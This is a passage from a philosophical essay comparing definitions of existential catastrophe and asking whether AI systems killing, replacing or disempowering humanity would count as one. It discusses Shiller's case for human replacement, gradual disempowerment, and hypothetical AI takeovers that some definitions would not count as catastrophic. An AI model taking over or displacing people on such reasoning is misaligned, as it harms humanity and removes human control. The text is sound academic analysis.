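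However, machines that were moral agents and understood what was missing might create other beings that could feel. Humanity's potential would then still exist, though the machines that controlled it could not enjoy the results. The loss would be permanent only if the machines never noticed the problem or could not fix it.

### A moral AI that most people did not want

Suppose a laboratory with a few thousand staff builds an AI that understands moral reasons and acts on them as reliably as the most conscientious people do. Most of the world opposed the project. Did "we" give rise to this AI?

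On the ordinary meaning of the words, we can "give rise to" something without planning to. The phrase describes where something came from, and an unplanned child comes from its parents as much as a planned one does. The word "somehow" makes the phrase looser still. "We" is harder to interpret, because most people had no part in the project and would have stopped it if they could. But people say that we split the atom, although hardly anyone was involved, and Ord's passage doesn't mention consent.

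The wider reading fits Ord's reason for including new moral agents. He cares about the capacity to respond to moral reasons, and the AI would have that capacity whether or not anybody had approved of its creation. A narrower reading could appeal to Ord's description of our potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human", since a project that a few people force on everybody else hardly seems a combined action. But that sentence is about humanity's potential, not about who belongs to humanity.

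Even if the AI belonged to humanity, that wouldn't make it right to have built it. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said he would want at least half of the people on Earth to think superintelligence was a good idea before anyone went ahead. He thought it "kind of crazy" to bring it about "against the will of almost everyone", and worried about condemning all future generations to live under its yoke. These remarks are about who has the right to decide, and don't settle whether the resulting machines would count as humanity.

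He also argued for caution on the basis of expected deaths. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, which he pointed out is more than died in the Second World War. This argument doesn't depend on how "humanity" is defined or on one's view of successors, because the figure includes only people alive today.

Ord says that "humanity" should *include* new moral agents, not that they may stand in for human beings. After the laboratory's success, humanity would consist of humans and machines. If the humans later died out, humanity would lose one part, perhaps the part most of us care about. But if the machines could still achieve most of what humanity might have achieved, it is hard to see how this loss would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

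Finneron-Burns goes a little further and writes that Ord "seems to suggest that he might" accept that nothing is wrong when conscious, flourishing machines take over from humans. The passage does not commit him to that, because an event can be a terrible wrong without being an existential catastrophe, as many massacres have been.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about one in ten. Under the wider meaning of "humanity", taken strictly, that figure excludes any future in which AI systems that are moral agents displace humans and do very well. When the interviewer asked in 2025 whether the number had gone up or down, Ord said he wasn't sure.

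In the same interview, Ord suggested a public discussion about a moratorium on AI beyond human level. One of his models was the moratorium on heritable genetic changes, which he thought could split humanity into different species. Bostrom had argued that crossing the species boundary need not be a catastrophe in any sense. Ord did not say it would be, but he thought we were nowhere near knowing how to manage it.

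He had in mind a moratorium on AI that later generations could lift. This matters because he had counted an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe. He thought a reversible moratorium had perhaps a 5% to 10% chance of working.

### "Humanity or its descendants"

Ord's qualifications are in his explanation, so a reader who sees only the definition will miss them. Michael Aird, who wrote the Convergence Analysis guide to the vocabulary, proposed a wording that includes them. In his wording, an existential catastrophe destroys the long-term potential of humanity "(or its 'descendants')" to cause morally valuable outcomes. The phrase about outcomes makes explicit that humanity matters partly for what it can bring about, for animals as well as for itself. It also rules out counting the potential to do terrible things as worth keeping.

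Aird proposed this wording but recommended keeping Ord's shorter version and remembering what it means. He thought the longer one might sound weirder and have less emotional force, and he wanted to stay consistent with established definitions. A reader of the guide made a similar point about another of Aird's suggestions, to say that a catastrophe destroys "the vast majority of" humanity's potential. The reader said that Ord had presumably been aiming for brevity and that four more words weren't worth it. Ord himself uses "humanity (or its descendants)" elsewhere in the book, when he discusses going extinct after fulfilling our potential.

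Aird preferred "descendants" to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" because another intelligent species might arise on Earth independently of us. But the word leaves out the ability to respond to moral reasons, which is part of Ord's explanation. An AI scientist that murdered its makers is arguably their descendant, whether or not it has that ability.

In a footnote to the guide, Aird adds a different condition. He does not count it as extinction if the descendant that replaces us is one "we'd be happy to be replaced by", such as emulations of human brains or a slightly different species that we evolve into. The murderous scientist presumably fails this condition. The moral AI that most people opposed is a harder case. They were not happy about it at the time, but "we'd be happy" could also refer to what they would think if they knew how the AI would behave. Ord's wording avoids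 this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anybody's approval.

### Human civilisation

Some writers on existential risk refer to civilisation. In a report on the risk from power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths that human civilisation could realistically take. This is close to Ord's definition, but it replaces potential with the value of realistic paths. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had discussed a definition based on expected value in 2015.

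The word "realistically" may not make much difference in practice. Suppose a global dictatorship has a one in a million chance of ever falling. A good future is then possible but hardly realistic. Ord would reach the same conclusion, because he counts the destruction of potential as nearly complete even when "some remote chance of recovery" remains.

"Human civilisation" is vaguer than "humanity" about AI successors. It suggests institutions, knowledge and ways of life more than a particular kind of being. If machines carried on human science, law and music, we might say that human civilisation had taken a new path, but if they destroyed all of it and started afresh, we would more naturally say that it had ended. The phrase leaves unclear how much the machines would have to keep for human civilisation to continue, and whether they would have to be moral agents.

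Carlsmith seems to hope for a future in which this problem doesn't arise. In the host's notes to a podcast interview, The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the successor is a civilisation that has become wiser, and AI is a set of tools that might help people think more clearly. Humans would still exist and make the decisions in such a future.

The philosopher William MacAskill often leaves out "human" and writes of civilisation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he argues that even if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, civilisation would continue in digital form, guided by the AI's values. He therefore treats an AI takeover more as a question of which values will shape the future than as a form of extinction. In this usage, the amoral AI scientists are a surviving civilisation. Ord would say that humanity is extinct, though he and MacAskill could agree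 about what had happened and how bad it was.

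## Would replacement by AI count as an existential catastrophe?

On the species-specific definition, replacement by AI is an existential catastrophe if it leaves no humans alive. On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, it depends on what the AI systems are like and what they do with the future. Many people will find it hard to accept that, under these two definitions, an AI could kill every human without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as it went on to build a good enough future.

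### Six futures

Six possible futures show where the definitions disagree. In the mildest, gradual change, people alter themselves over many generations until only posthumans remain, and the posthumans flourish. In a worthless takeover, an AI kills everyone and fills the reachable part of space with something nobody could value, such as machines that calculate digits of pi forever. In unconscious succession, humans are replaced by machines that do science and run an economy but feel nothing.

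The other three cases are harder to judge. In a conscious takeover, an AI kills everyone and then builds a civilisation of conscious beings who enjoy their lives, make art and care about right and wrong. A willing handover leads to the same civilisation, but people choose it freely, stop having children and die in comfort. In powerless survival, humans live on but permanently lose all influence over what happens.

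| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Species-specific definition | Bostrom (2013) | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Yes | No | No, if the posthumans are moral agents |
| Worthless takeover | Yes | Yes, through lost potential | Yes |
| Unconscious succession | Yes | Yes, as a flawed realization | Yes, if the loss is permanent |
| Conscious takeover | Yes | No, if AI counts as life | No, because the new beings are moral agents |
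| Willing handover | Yes | No, if AI counts as life | No, for the same reason |
| Powerless survival | No | Depends on the future the AIs create | Probably yes if the AIs are not moral agents; otherwise it depends on their future |

If existential catastrophe means the end of *Homo sapiens*, the only test is whether any members of the species are left. A gradual change that leaves none is a catastrophe, even if nobody dies early or regrets anything. If humans survive but have no power, that doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, however badly they live.

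The extinction clause in Bostrom's definition applies only if intelligent life from Earth dies out before technological maturity. If AI systems qualify as intelligent life, the clause applies to none of the six futures, because each still contains humans, posthumans or AIs. Every verdict in his column then depends on the potential clause, which requires a judgement about how good the future is.

To apply Ord's single clause, we have to ask whether anyone who belongs to humanity is left, and then whether they can still achieve most of what humanity might have achieved. The conscious takeover complicates this. Suppose the AI that did the killing could not respond to moral reasons, but a century later built beings who could. Humanity in Ord's sense would have vanished and then reappeared. If it was always going to reappear, its potential was presumably never destroyed.

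None of the three definitions depends on consent, so the conscious takeover and the willing handover get the same verdict in every column, even though the takeover begins with eight billion murders and the handover with a free choice.

### When an AI kills everyone, has intelligent life died out?

Bostrom seems to have answered this question both ways. One of the bangs on his 2002 list is a superintelligence whose makers gave it the wrong goals. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to end Earth-originating intelligent life, and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets switched off. Two sections later, he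 also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the shrieks. He gives it a single sentence and doesn't say whether anyone survives.

The same outcome can't be both a bang and a shriek, because intelligent life dies out in the first and survives in the second. Perhaps Bostrom was thinking only of humankind when he wrote the earlier entry. He may also have had two different outcomes in mind, one in which the machine kills everyone and one in which people live on under its rule. Or he may have thought that a machine that only calculates isn't intelligent life. That last reading fits badly with his later definition of "intelligent", because a machine that can take planets apart presumably has the capacity for science and technology, however it uses that capacity.

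In 2002 it mattered little whether replacement by AI was classed as a bang or a shriek, because both were existential disasters and a solar system full of calculators is worthless on almost any view. The classification starts to matter when the AI's civilisation is good. If the death of all humans is a bang, it is an existential disaster whatever the AI does next. If it can only be a shriek, we have to ask how much of value the AI achieves, and in the conscious takeover it achieves a great deal.

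By 2013 Bostrom had moved towards the view that humanity could survive as machines. He classed the replacement of biological intelligence by unconscious machines as a flawed realization rather than as human extinction. If unconscious machines are enough for "humanity" to survive, conscious ones are too.

The number of people killed hardly affects whether replacement by AI counts as an existential catastrophe under the potential clause. Eight billion deaths are less than one part in a million of Bostrom's smallest estimate of the future lives at stake, 10<sup>16</sup>, and less than one part in 10<sup>42</sup> of his estimate for emulated minds, 10<sup>52</sup>. The clause covers only drastic losses, so if we measure potential by adding up lives, killing everyone now alive does not come close to meeting it.

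The answer would change if we gave special weight to the people alive today, since none of them lives to see the AI's civilisation. But then we would also have to condemn Bostrom's smooth eighty-year transition and almost any other good future that arrives after we are dead.

It is also unclear how good the AI's civilisation would have to be for replacement not to count as an existential catastrophe. If the best future open to humans scored 100, an AI civilisation that scored 2 would be a drastic loss and one that scored 90 would not, but Bostrom gives no cut-off between them. Some writers instead compare the AI's future with what would probably have happened otherwise, which could score well below 100, so they can reach a different verdict on the same civilisation.

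### Is an AI alive?

One could try to avoid these conclusions by denying that an AI is "life", because AI systems don't eat, breathe or grow. If only organisms are alive, intelligent life from Earth ends with the last human, and any AI that kills everyone before technological maturity causes an existential catastrophe under the extinction clause alone.

Uploads don't eat or breathe either, yet Bostrom classed takeover by a selfish upload as a shriek, so he thought of the upload as a form of posthumanity. If nothing that runs on a computer is alive, then intelligent life would have died out in a world where everybody had happily uploaded. All the minds in Bostrom's largest estimates of what we stand to lose would also not be alive.

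A less restrictive test is whether the machines reproduce and evolve. Bostrom expected them to do both. By this test, a population of AIs would be alive, but a single machine that never copied itself might not be. It would be strange for survival or extinction to depend on whether the AI that killed humanity had copied itself.

We could also reserve the word "life" for conscious beings. Replacement by unconscious AI would then count as extinction rather than a flawed realization, which some people may prefer. But it would still be an existential catastrophe, and a takeover by conscious AI would still not be one. To count the conscious takeover as a catastrophe, we need a reason to exclude the AI's civilisation that doesn't also exclude our own uploaded descendants. The word "life" doesn't provide such a reason, but where the beings came from or what they did to us might.

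### Good extinction and bad extinction

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, gave a counterexample to the species-specific definition and another to Bostrom's. In the first, natural selection turns us over millions of years into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, whose members are wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we are. They invent technologies that could destroy the universe and work out how to stop anyone from using them that way. This counts as an existential catastrophe under the species-specific definition because *Homo sapiens* is gone, although it looks like very good news. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

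In the Problem of Bad Extinction, the first person to become an upload is a religious extremist. The upload copies itself into a society of minds with the same beliefs, and they soon make themselves far more intelligent than any human. They destroy humanity, settle the cosmos, grow enormously rich and "generally live happily ever after". Everyone we know has died violently, but by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and its potential seems intact.

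Torres says that Bostrom counts such an outcome as an existential risk, and that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* explains at length how to prevent it. But Bostrom may count it because of the narrow world that would result, rather than because of the killing. That was his reason for calling the selfish upload's takeover a shriek, and the extremists' world might be just as narrow. Minds that could never question a false creed might miss most of what makes a future worth having. Torres concedes in a footnote that the example assumes something like the transhumanist idea of potential, in which technology and growth are what matter.

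This reply works only because the uploads are extremists. If kind and open-minded beings killed us instead, the case would become the conscious takeover, and nothing would be obviously wrong with the world they built afterward. Bostrom would then have to accept the verdict or change the definition.

In 2015, Torres proposed changing the definition of existential catastrophe so that its victims are "either our current population or any future population that we care about". Under this definition, the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* is not a catastrophe because we would be glad to become that species, but the extremists' victory is one because we don't want them to destroy our lineage.

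The proposal gives the right answers in the two cases Torres designed it for, but one difficulty in other cases is deciding who "we" are. A transhumanist might care as much about the conscious AIs that succeed us as about human grandchildren, while a neighbour cares only about the grandchildren. They could agree about every fact of the willing handover and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because each would have a different "we" in mind. People already disagree about what counts as a good future, as Torres observes. An anarcho-primitivist may think that life reaches its full potential only when people go back to hunting and gathering. The new wording would add a disagreement about who has to survive.

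Another difficulty is that people can care about the wrong things. Suppose that everyone comes to love a generation of charming machines, hands the world over to them and dies out, and that the machines feel nothing. The machines are a future population that we care about, so the handover doesn't seem to be a catastrophe. Torres partially answers this in another footnote, which adds populations we "would care about if we knew about them". If we extend that to what we would care about if we knew all the relevant facts, the machines no longer count. But we then have to work out what well-informed people would value, which is close to the judgement we already had to make to apply Bostrom's word "desirable".

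The proposal also conflates caring about a group with wanting it to replace us. A mother can care deeply about a son who has murdered the rest of the family. Humans might feel the same way about AIs they had built, even while those AIs were killing them. If caring about the AIs is enough to make them the bearer, the conscious takeover is again no catastrophe. Torres avoids this result in the extremists' case by appealing to what we want to *happen* to our lineage. That appeal is sensible, but a preference about the event doesn't identify which population has to survive.

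### Maxipok and the choice between good futures

Bostrom intended the concept of existential catastrophe to guide action. His rule for using it, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one with no existential disaster. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because we can never rule out extinction completely, following maximin would mean doing whatever would be best if extinction were coming anyway, which Bostrom remarks would have us all start partying.

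Maxipok ranks actions only by their chance of an okay outcome and ignores differences between okay outcomes. Who counts as a survivor therefore makes a large difference to what it recommends. Suppose a government must choose between developing AI slowly and developing it fast, and believes the following:

| | Good future led by humans | Equally good future led by AI, with no humans | Existential catastrophe on any definition |
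|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Fast | 10% | 62% | 28% |

These invented numbers illustrate the rule. Under a bearer-neutral definition, the slow policy has a 70% chance of an okay outcome and the fast one has 72%, so maxipok favours going fast, even though this lowers the chance that any humans survive from 70% to 10%. Under a species-specific definition, the fast policy has only a 10% chance of an okay outcome, so maxipok strongly favours going slowly. If the two policies had equal chances of catastrophe under the bearer-neutral definition, maxipok would give no reason to prefer the future with people in it.

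A bearer-neutral maxipok may still favour human-led futures, because we know more about what human lives are like. If the government thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious, and that a future without consciousness would be worthless, the fast policy's chance of an okay outcome drops to 10% plus half of 62%, or 41%. Going slowly is then much better. This preference for humans rests on uncertainty, so it would disappear if scientists learned to tell whether a machine was conscious.

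Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that human extinction is almost certain to happen eventually. If what we value is flourishing, science and art, and machines could have all of these, then perhaps we should worry less about delaying our extinction and more about making sure that such machines exist before it happens. She presents this as a consequence of bearer-neutral views like Bostrom's and Ord's, which she rejects. On her own definition, humanity ends if AI replaces human beings, even if the AI can do everything that humans can.

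Bostrom did not draw this conclusion. In 2002 he thought it would be good to have superintelligence early because it would help reduce other risks, but he imagined it advising us on policy and helping us build defences against nanotechnology. He also described maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and said there are "clearly" other moral objectives. Not killing anyone is presumably one of them. Someone who follows maxipok can therefore refuse to build the murderous AI even if its civilisation would technically count as an okay outcome.

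### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Bringing about an outcome can be wrong even if the outcome is not an existential catastrophe. The willing handover is less obviously wrong than the conscious takeover, but showing that it would be a good idea takes a further argument. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) tries to supply one.

Shiller assumes we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally. They could fall in love, write novels and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. He also assumes that building them without our vices will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, whether or not we enjoyed it, and left us with bodies that decay, desires we can't satisfy and a tendency to be cruel. Our creations could be wise, loyal, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

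Shiller's moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if different people will then be born. Large decisions change who is born because they affect who meets whom. The people who live in a future we have polluted might never have existed if we had been more careful, so it is difficult to say that we made them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain of our own. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should also accept the duty to benefit the future, because when our choices determine who will exist, harming the future and failing to benefit it both mean choosing a future with less well-being over one with more.

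He adds that a duty only to avoid harm would be paralysing. Nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future, and we could never justify one if its good effects carried no moral weight.

Land, energy and raw materials are limited. Shiller argues that if artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do, we should let them, and "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room. He rules out force and isn't asking anybody to commit suicide. Each generation of humans would be smaller than the one before, and the last would live alongside its artificial children. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy might permit people to go on having babies.

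Shiller's conditions are much more demanding than Bostrom's. Under Bostrom's definition, the conscious takeover and the willing handover both avoid existential catastrophe if the AIs do well enough, which can include doing somewhat worse than we would have done. Shiller requires the successors' lives to be significantly better than human lives, present people to lose little, and nobody to be forced. The conscious takeover fails the last two conditions. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's definition and reject Shiller's proposal. A supporter of the species-specific definition could even agree with Shiller that we should let ourselves die out, and say that this existential catastrophe would be worth it.

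One objection is that a life without struggle might be shallow. He replies that we could give the new beings whatever limitations would do them good, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. Another objection is that we might instead use medicine and genetics to perfect ourselves. He thinks starting from scratch would probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space.

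Shiller's third objector says that the world is richer for having humans in it. He answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that in any case we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. Under the species-specific definition, no existential catastrophe would have occurred if a few thousand people lived on in a reserve while machines took over everything else, because *Homo sapiens* would not be extinct.

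Shiller acknowledges that readers may take the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could deny that we can create conscious machines, or that we could ever know we had. They might also think that humans have a value nothing else could replace, or that we owe future generations very little. He finds the doubt about consciousness very reasonable, but warns that it doesn't answer the moral question. Someone who opposes replacement only because machines can't feel would have no objection left if they turned out to feel.

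### People who survive without power

Shiller's token communities would presumably have little say in how the machines ran the world. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could leave all of humanity in that position without anyone choosing it, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments have to take some account of what people want because they can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the same jobs better and more cheaply, that pressure weakens. A state that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms and countries that insist on keeping humans in charge also lose ground to competitors that don't.

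Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could be hard to stop, even if people tried to use elections to protect their economic position. As companies grow rich on AI, they can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people. Humans would eventually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, and the loss would be "effectively irreversible". They call this an existential catastrophe because the loss would be worldwide and permanent. It might also lead to extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that the machines could use for other things.

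If extinction followed, the species-specific definition would apply, but only at that point. Before then, the case for calling disempowerment existential rests on lost potential, and it depends on whose potential is meant. If it is the potential of biological humans, the argument is straightforward, because people who can't affect the future can't achieve much in it. On Bostrom's definition, the argument needs the further premise that the AI-run future would have little value. The account itself gives some support for this premise, since institutions that competed only for growth and no longer needed to please anyone might produce very little that anybody would value. But if the AIs were conscious and flourishing, intelligent life from Earth could be doing very well while humans had no power.

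One reader of the argument compared humanity's position to that of European aristocrats after the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost most of their power as a class, but many still lived comfortably, and most other people became better off. Humans could likewise own land and shares, trade with AIs and rely on the law for protection. Another reader objected that superintelligent AIs would manage capital better than humans and might eventually own nearly all of it.

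Both could be right. Suppose humans and AIs start with equal wealth, and human investments grow by 5% a year while AI investments grow by 10%. After a century, humans own less than 1% of everything, but they are about 130 times richer than they were. Bostrom distinguished between relative and absolute decline when he outlined an evolutionary whimper at the end of his 2002 paper. With nearly perfect property rights, he thought, beings who spent part of their resources on things like play would only fall behind in relative terms. Without such rights, they might die out. Even relative decline could be a whimper if beings of no value came to control enough of the universe. So on Bostrom's approach, whether it is a catastrophe for humans to own only 1% depends on what happens in the other 99%.

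Ord's view gives a similar answer if the AIs are moral agents, because they then belong to humanity and their influence is part of humanity's. If the AIs are not moral agents, humanity consists only of the people who have lost control. Those people might be rich and safe, but they could no longer end an injustice or change the direction of the future unless the AIs allowed it. Losing control in this way seems to destroy most of humanity's potential.

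Disempowerment may not go this far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how societies used them. He expects AI to provoke political movements and perhaps serious conflict, some of it before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they believe is coming. He concludes that we should expect more varied futures, including sudden breaks and reversals, but he doesn't offer this as reassurance. A society that fought over AI might keep its influence, or the conflict might destroy it.

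*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a narrower doubt. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and the paper questions why they would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves if their AI systems did what they wanted. They could even ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether they were heading for disaster. The more likely result might be that most people lose their influence and a small group keeps it.

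Bostrom considered a similar case in 2002, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The whole future might then reflect that group's values. Whether he classed this as a "shriek" depended on what those values were. The billions of people with no say would still be alive, so it would not be an existential catastrophe on the species-specific definition.

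## Can the catastrophe be defined by lost value, without naming who must survive?

Defining an existential catastrophe by lost value only partly avoids naming who must survive. If we define it as a huge loss of value, we no longer need to ask whether an AI is "life" or a moral agent. But a loss is huge only in comparison with something. The usual comparison is with human extinction, so we still have to decide who dies in that extinction.

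Greaves works out this approach in detail. She first defines the catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then changes the definition each time it gives the wrong answer.

### Why sentience matters, and why it isn't enough

Greaves's objection to naming the species applies to replacement as well as to gradual evolution. Another kind of being, such as an AI we built or a competitor that evolved, might replace *Homo sapiens*. She thinks this need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view" if the newcomers have the two properties that make humans special, intelligence and sentience.

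That suggests a definition in terms of intelligent, sentient life on Earth. But little would be lost if the Earth became uninhabitable after people had built thriving settlements on other planets. Greaves therefore changes "on Earth" to "Earth-originating", which also stops an unrelated alien civilisation from making up for our extinction. Her resulting definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

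This wording adds "sentient" to the first half of Bostrom's definition. Greaves thinks human extinction would be so bad partly because humans have a much greater capacity for well-being than most other animals. A machine that feels nothing has no well-being, however intelligent it is. If unconscious machines replaced everyone, Bostrom would have to say that intelligent life had survived but achieved little of value. The new wording counts this as extinction. To apply it, we have to find out whether the machines can feel, rather than judge the value of their civilisation.

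But Greaves writes in a footnote that what we want most fundamentally is for "large numbers of high-welfare entities" to exist throughout the long future. An AI without feelings might take over, leave no humans alive, and then bring this about by filling a thousand planets with creatures who enjoy their lives. Intelligent sentient life would have died out with the last human under the main text's definition, but under the footnote the takeover need not be an existential catastrophe.

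Sentience has the same weakness as membership of the human species. Sentience is a good sign that a future will contain happy lives, but such lives can exist even if the beings in charge have no feelings. If good lives are what matter, it seems simpler to measure how much good is lost than to list the survivors' properties.

Greaves also points out that some disasters are about as bad as extinction without causing it. Her examples include permanent collapse, permanent dictatorship, and extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In the climate case, humanity might last just as long as it otherwise would have, but with far fewer people alive at any time. She therefore uses extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

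Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word for an event that everyone survives, but she keeps the established term. She suggests that what ceases to exist in such cases may be a flourishing future.

### A large fraction of expected value

An earlier definition also does not name who must survive. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by probability.

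They developed the definition by thinking about dictatorships. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If an existential catastrophe is the end of our descendants, it happens when the volcano erupts. But the takeover did most of the damage, because after it something was bound to kill everyone eventually. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover, which permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

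Now suppose the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether the takeover is still an existential catastrophe, and that either answer is odd. The takeover is the kind of event we should try hard to prevent, so it seems wrong to leave it out. But if we call it an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent.

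Expected value avoids the difficulty because it can fall by degrees. If a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 5. If escape later becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count these as two existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the expected value that remained.

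If people do escape, expected value jumps from 5 back to 100. The paper calls such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and calls the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because it may have made the Earth's future far more valuable.

Human extinction could also be an existential eucatastrophe. Suppose a human-led future is worth only 30 on average, because we would probably ruin it, while a future led by our AI successors is worth 60. Replacing us would then double the expected value of the future. This would qualify under Greaves's definition, which requires a eucatastrophe to raise expected value by an amount comparable to the expected value beforehand. If Shiller is right about how good the successors' lives would be, his case for letting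 AI successors replace us might be a case for an existential eucatastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people reduce existential risk by averting particular threats, while others increase existential hope by preparing the world for whatever comes. Greaves doubts that the two activities are so different. Suppose a treaty has an even chance of passing, and the future is worth 100 if it passes and 10 if it fails. The current expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45, so anyone who makes success more likely both reduces risk and increases hope. If the treaty were already 95% certain to pass, success would add only 4.5 and failure would subtract 85.5, and it would be natural to talk only about risk.

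### The formula

"A large fraction of expected value" leaves open what the fraction is a fraction of. The universe may contain valuable things that have nothing to do with us. Greaves therefore adds the words "of the future of humanity", and measures that future by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

*V*<sub>now</sub> − *V*<sub>C</sub> > α × (*V*<sub>now</sub> − *V*<sub>X</sub>)

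Here *V*<sub>now</sub> is the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*<sub>C</sub> is its expected value if *C* happens, and *V*<sub>X</sub> is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the loss from *C*, and the right side is the threshold, a fraction α (alpha) of the loss from extinction. Greaves says that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%, and leaves it vague because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Both sides are differences in value, so the comparison doesn't depend on where the zero of the value scale is set.

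Suppose a human-led future is worth 100, a future with no successors is worth 0, and α is 0.5, so the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a loss of 50. Now suppose AI systems replace all humans, and there is a 60% chance that their future is also worth 100. Otherwise it is worth 0, perhaps because the systems turn out to feel nothing. The expected value after replacement is 60, so the expected loss is 40 and replacement is not an existential catastrophe. If the chance of a good AI future is 30%, the expected loss is 70 and replacement is an existential catastrophe.

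If α is 0.9, the threshold is 90, and replacement counts as an existential catastrophe only if the chance of a good AI future is below 10%. The choice between 50% and 90%, which Greaves regards as fairly arbitrary, can therefore determine whether replacement qualifies.

The test also works only if human extinction would be bad. Some people believe it would be good, because of what humans do to other animals. If immediate extinction would *improve* the future by 100, the right side of the formula becomes −50. Dropping a teacup loses roughly no value, which is more than −50, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says people who disagree would need a different benchmark. Those worried about animals might set the threshold by counting only the value of human lives in themselves.

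### Judging by the odds or by the result

Suppose the AIs with a 60% chance of a good future replace us and turn out to feel nothing, so all the value is lost. By the formula, the replacement still wasn't an existential catastrophe, because it reduced expected value by only 40, given the evidence available beforehand.

Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by its results, as whatever actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Replacement by the unfeeling AIs would then count. Beforehand, we could say only that replacement had a 40% chance of being an existential catastrophe.

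A definition based on results also counts some ordinary events as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom that day, and so who is later born. If someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not absurd, because it doesn't imply that anyone should have spent money on preventing it.

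We could exclude such cases by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, but Greaves points out that this would exclude extinction too. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami are part of what we mean by the tsunami, whereas the dictatorship isn't part of crossing the road. Most of what we lose in an extinction is the long future that never happens, and that isn't part of the event either.

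She prefers to judge by the odds, but we then have to say whose odds. She uses evidential probability, which is how likely something is given everything the person judging it knows, whether or not that person reasons well. So an event is an existential catastrophe only relative to some body of evidence. An engineer who has studied the AIs might have good grounds for a 60% chance that they are conscious, while a minister who has seen only a summary has grounds for 30%. The same replacement is then an existential catastrophe relative to the minister's evidence but not the engineer's.

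Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. If whether a machine can feel depends on its design and not on luck, the objective chance that a given machine is conscious is presumably either 0 or 1. In the example, the loss from replacement would then be either 100 or nothing, whatever the engineer and the minister had reason to believe. This reading is attractive, but nobody could apply the definition without first solving the problem of machine consciousness.

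Greaves discusses more everyday objective chances, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She worries that the chance depends on how we describe the situation. Psychology, biology and social science might all give different figures, and it is hard to say which is the right one to use.

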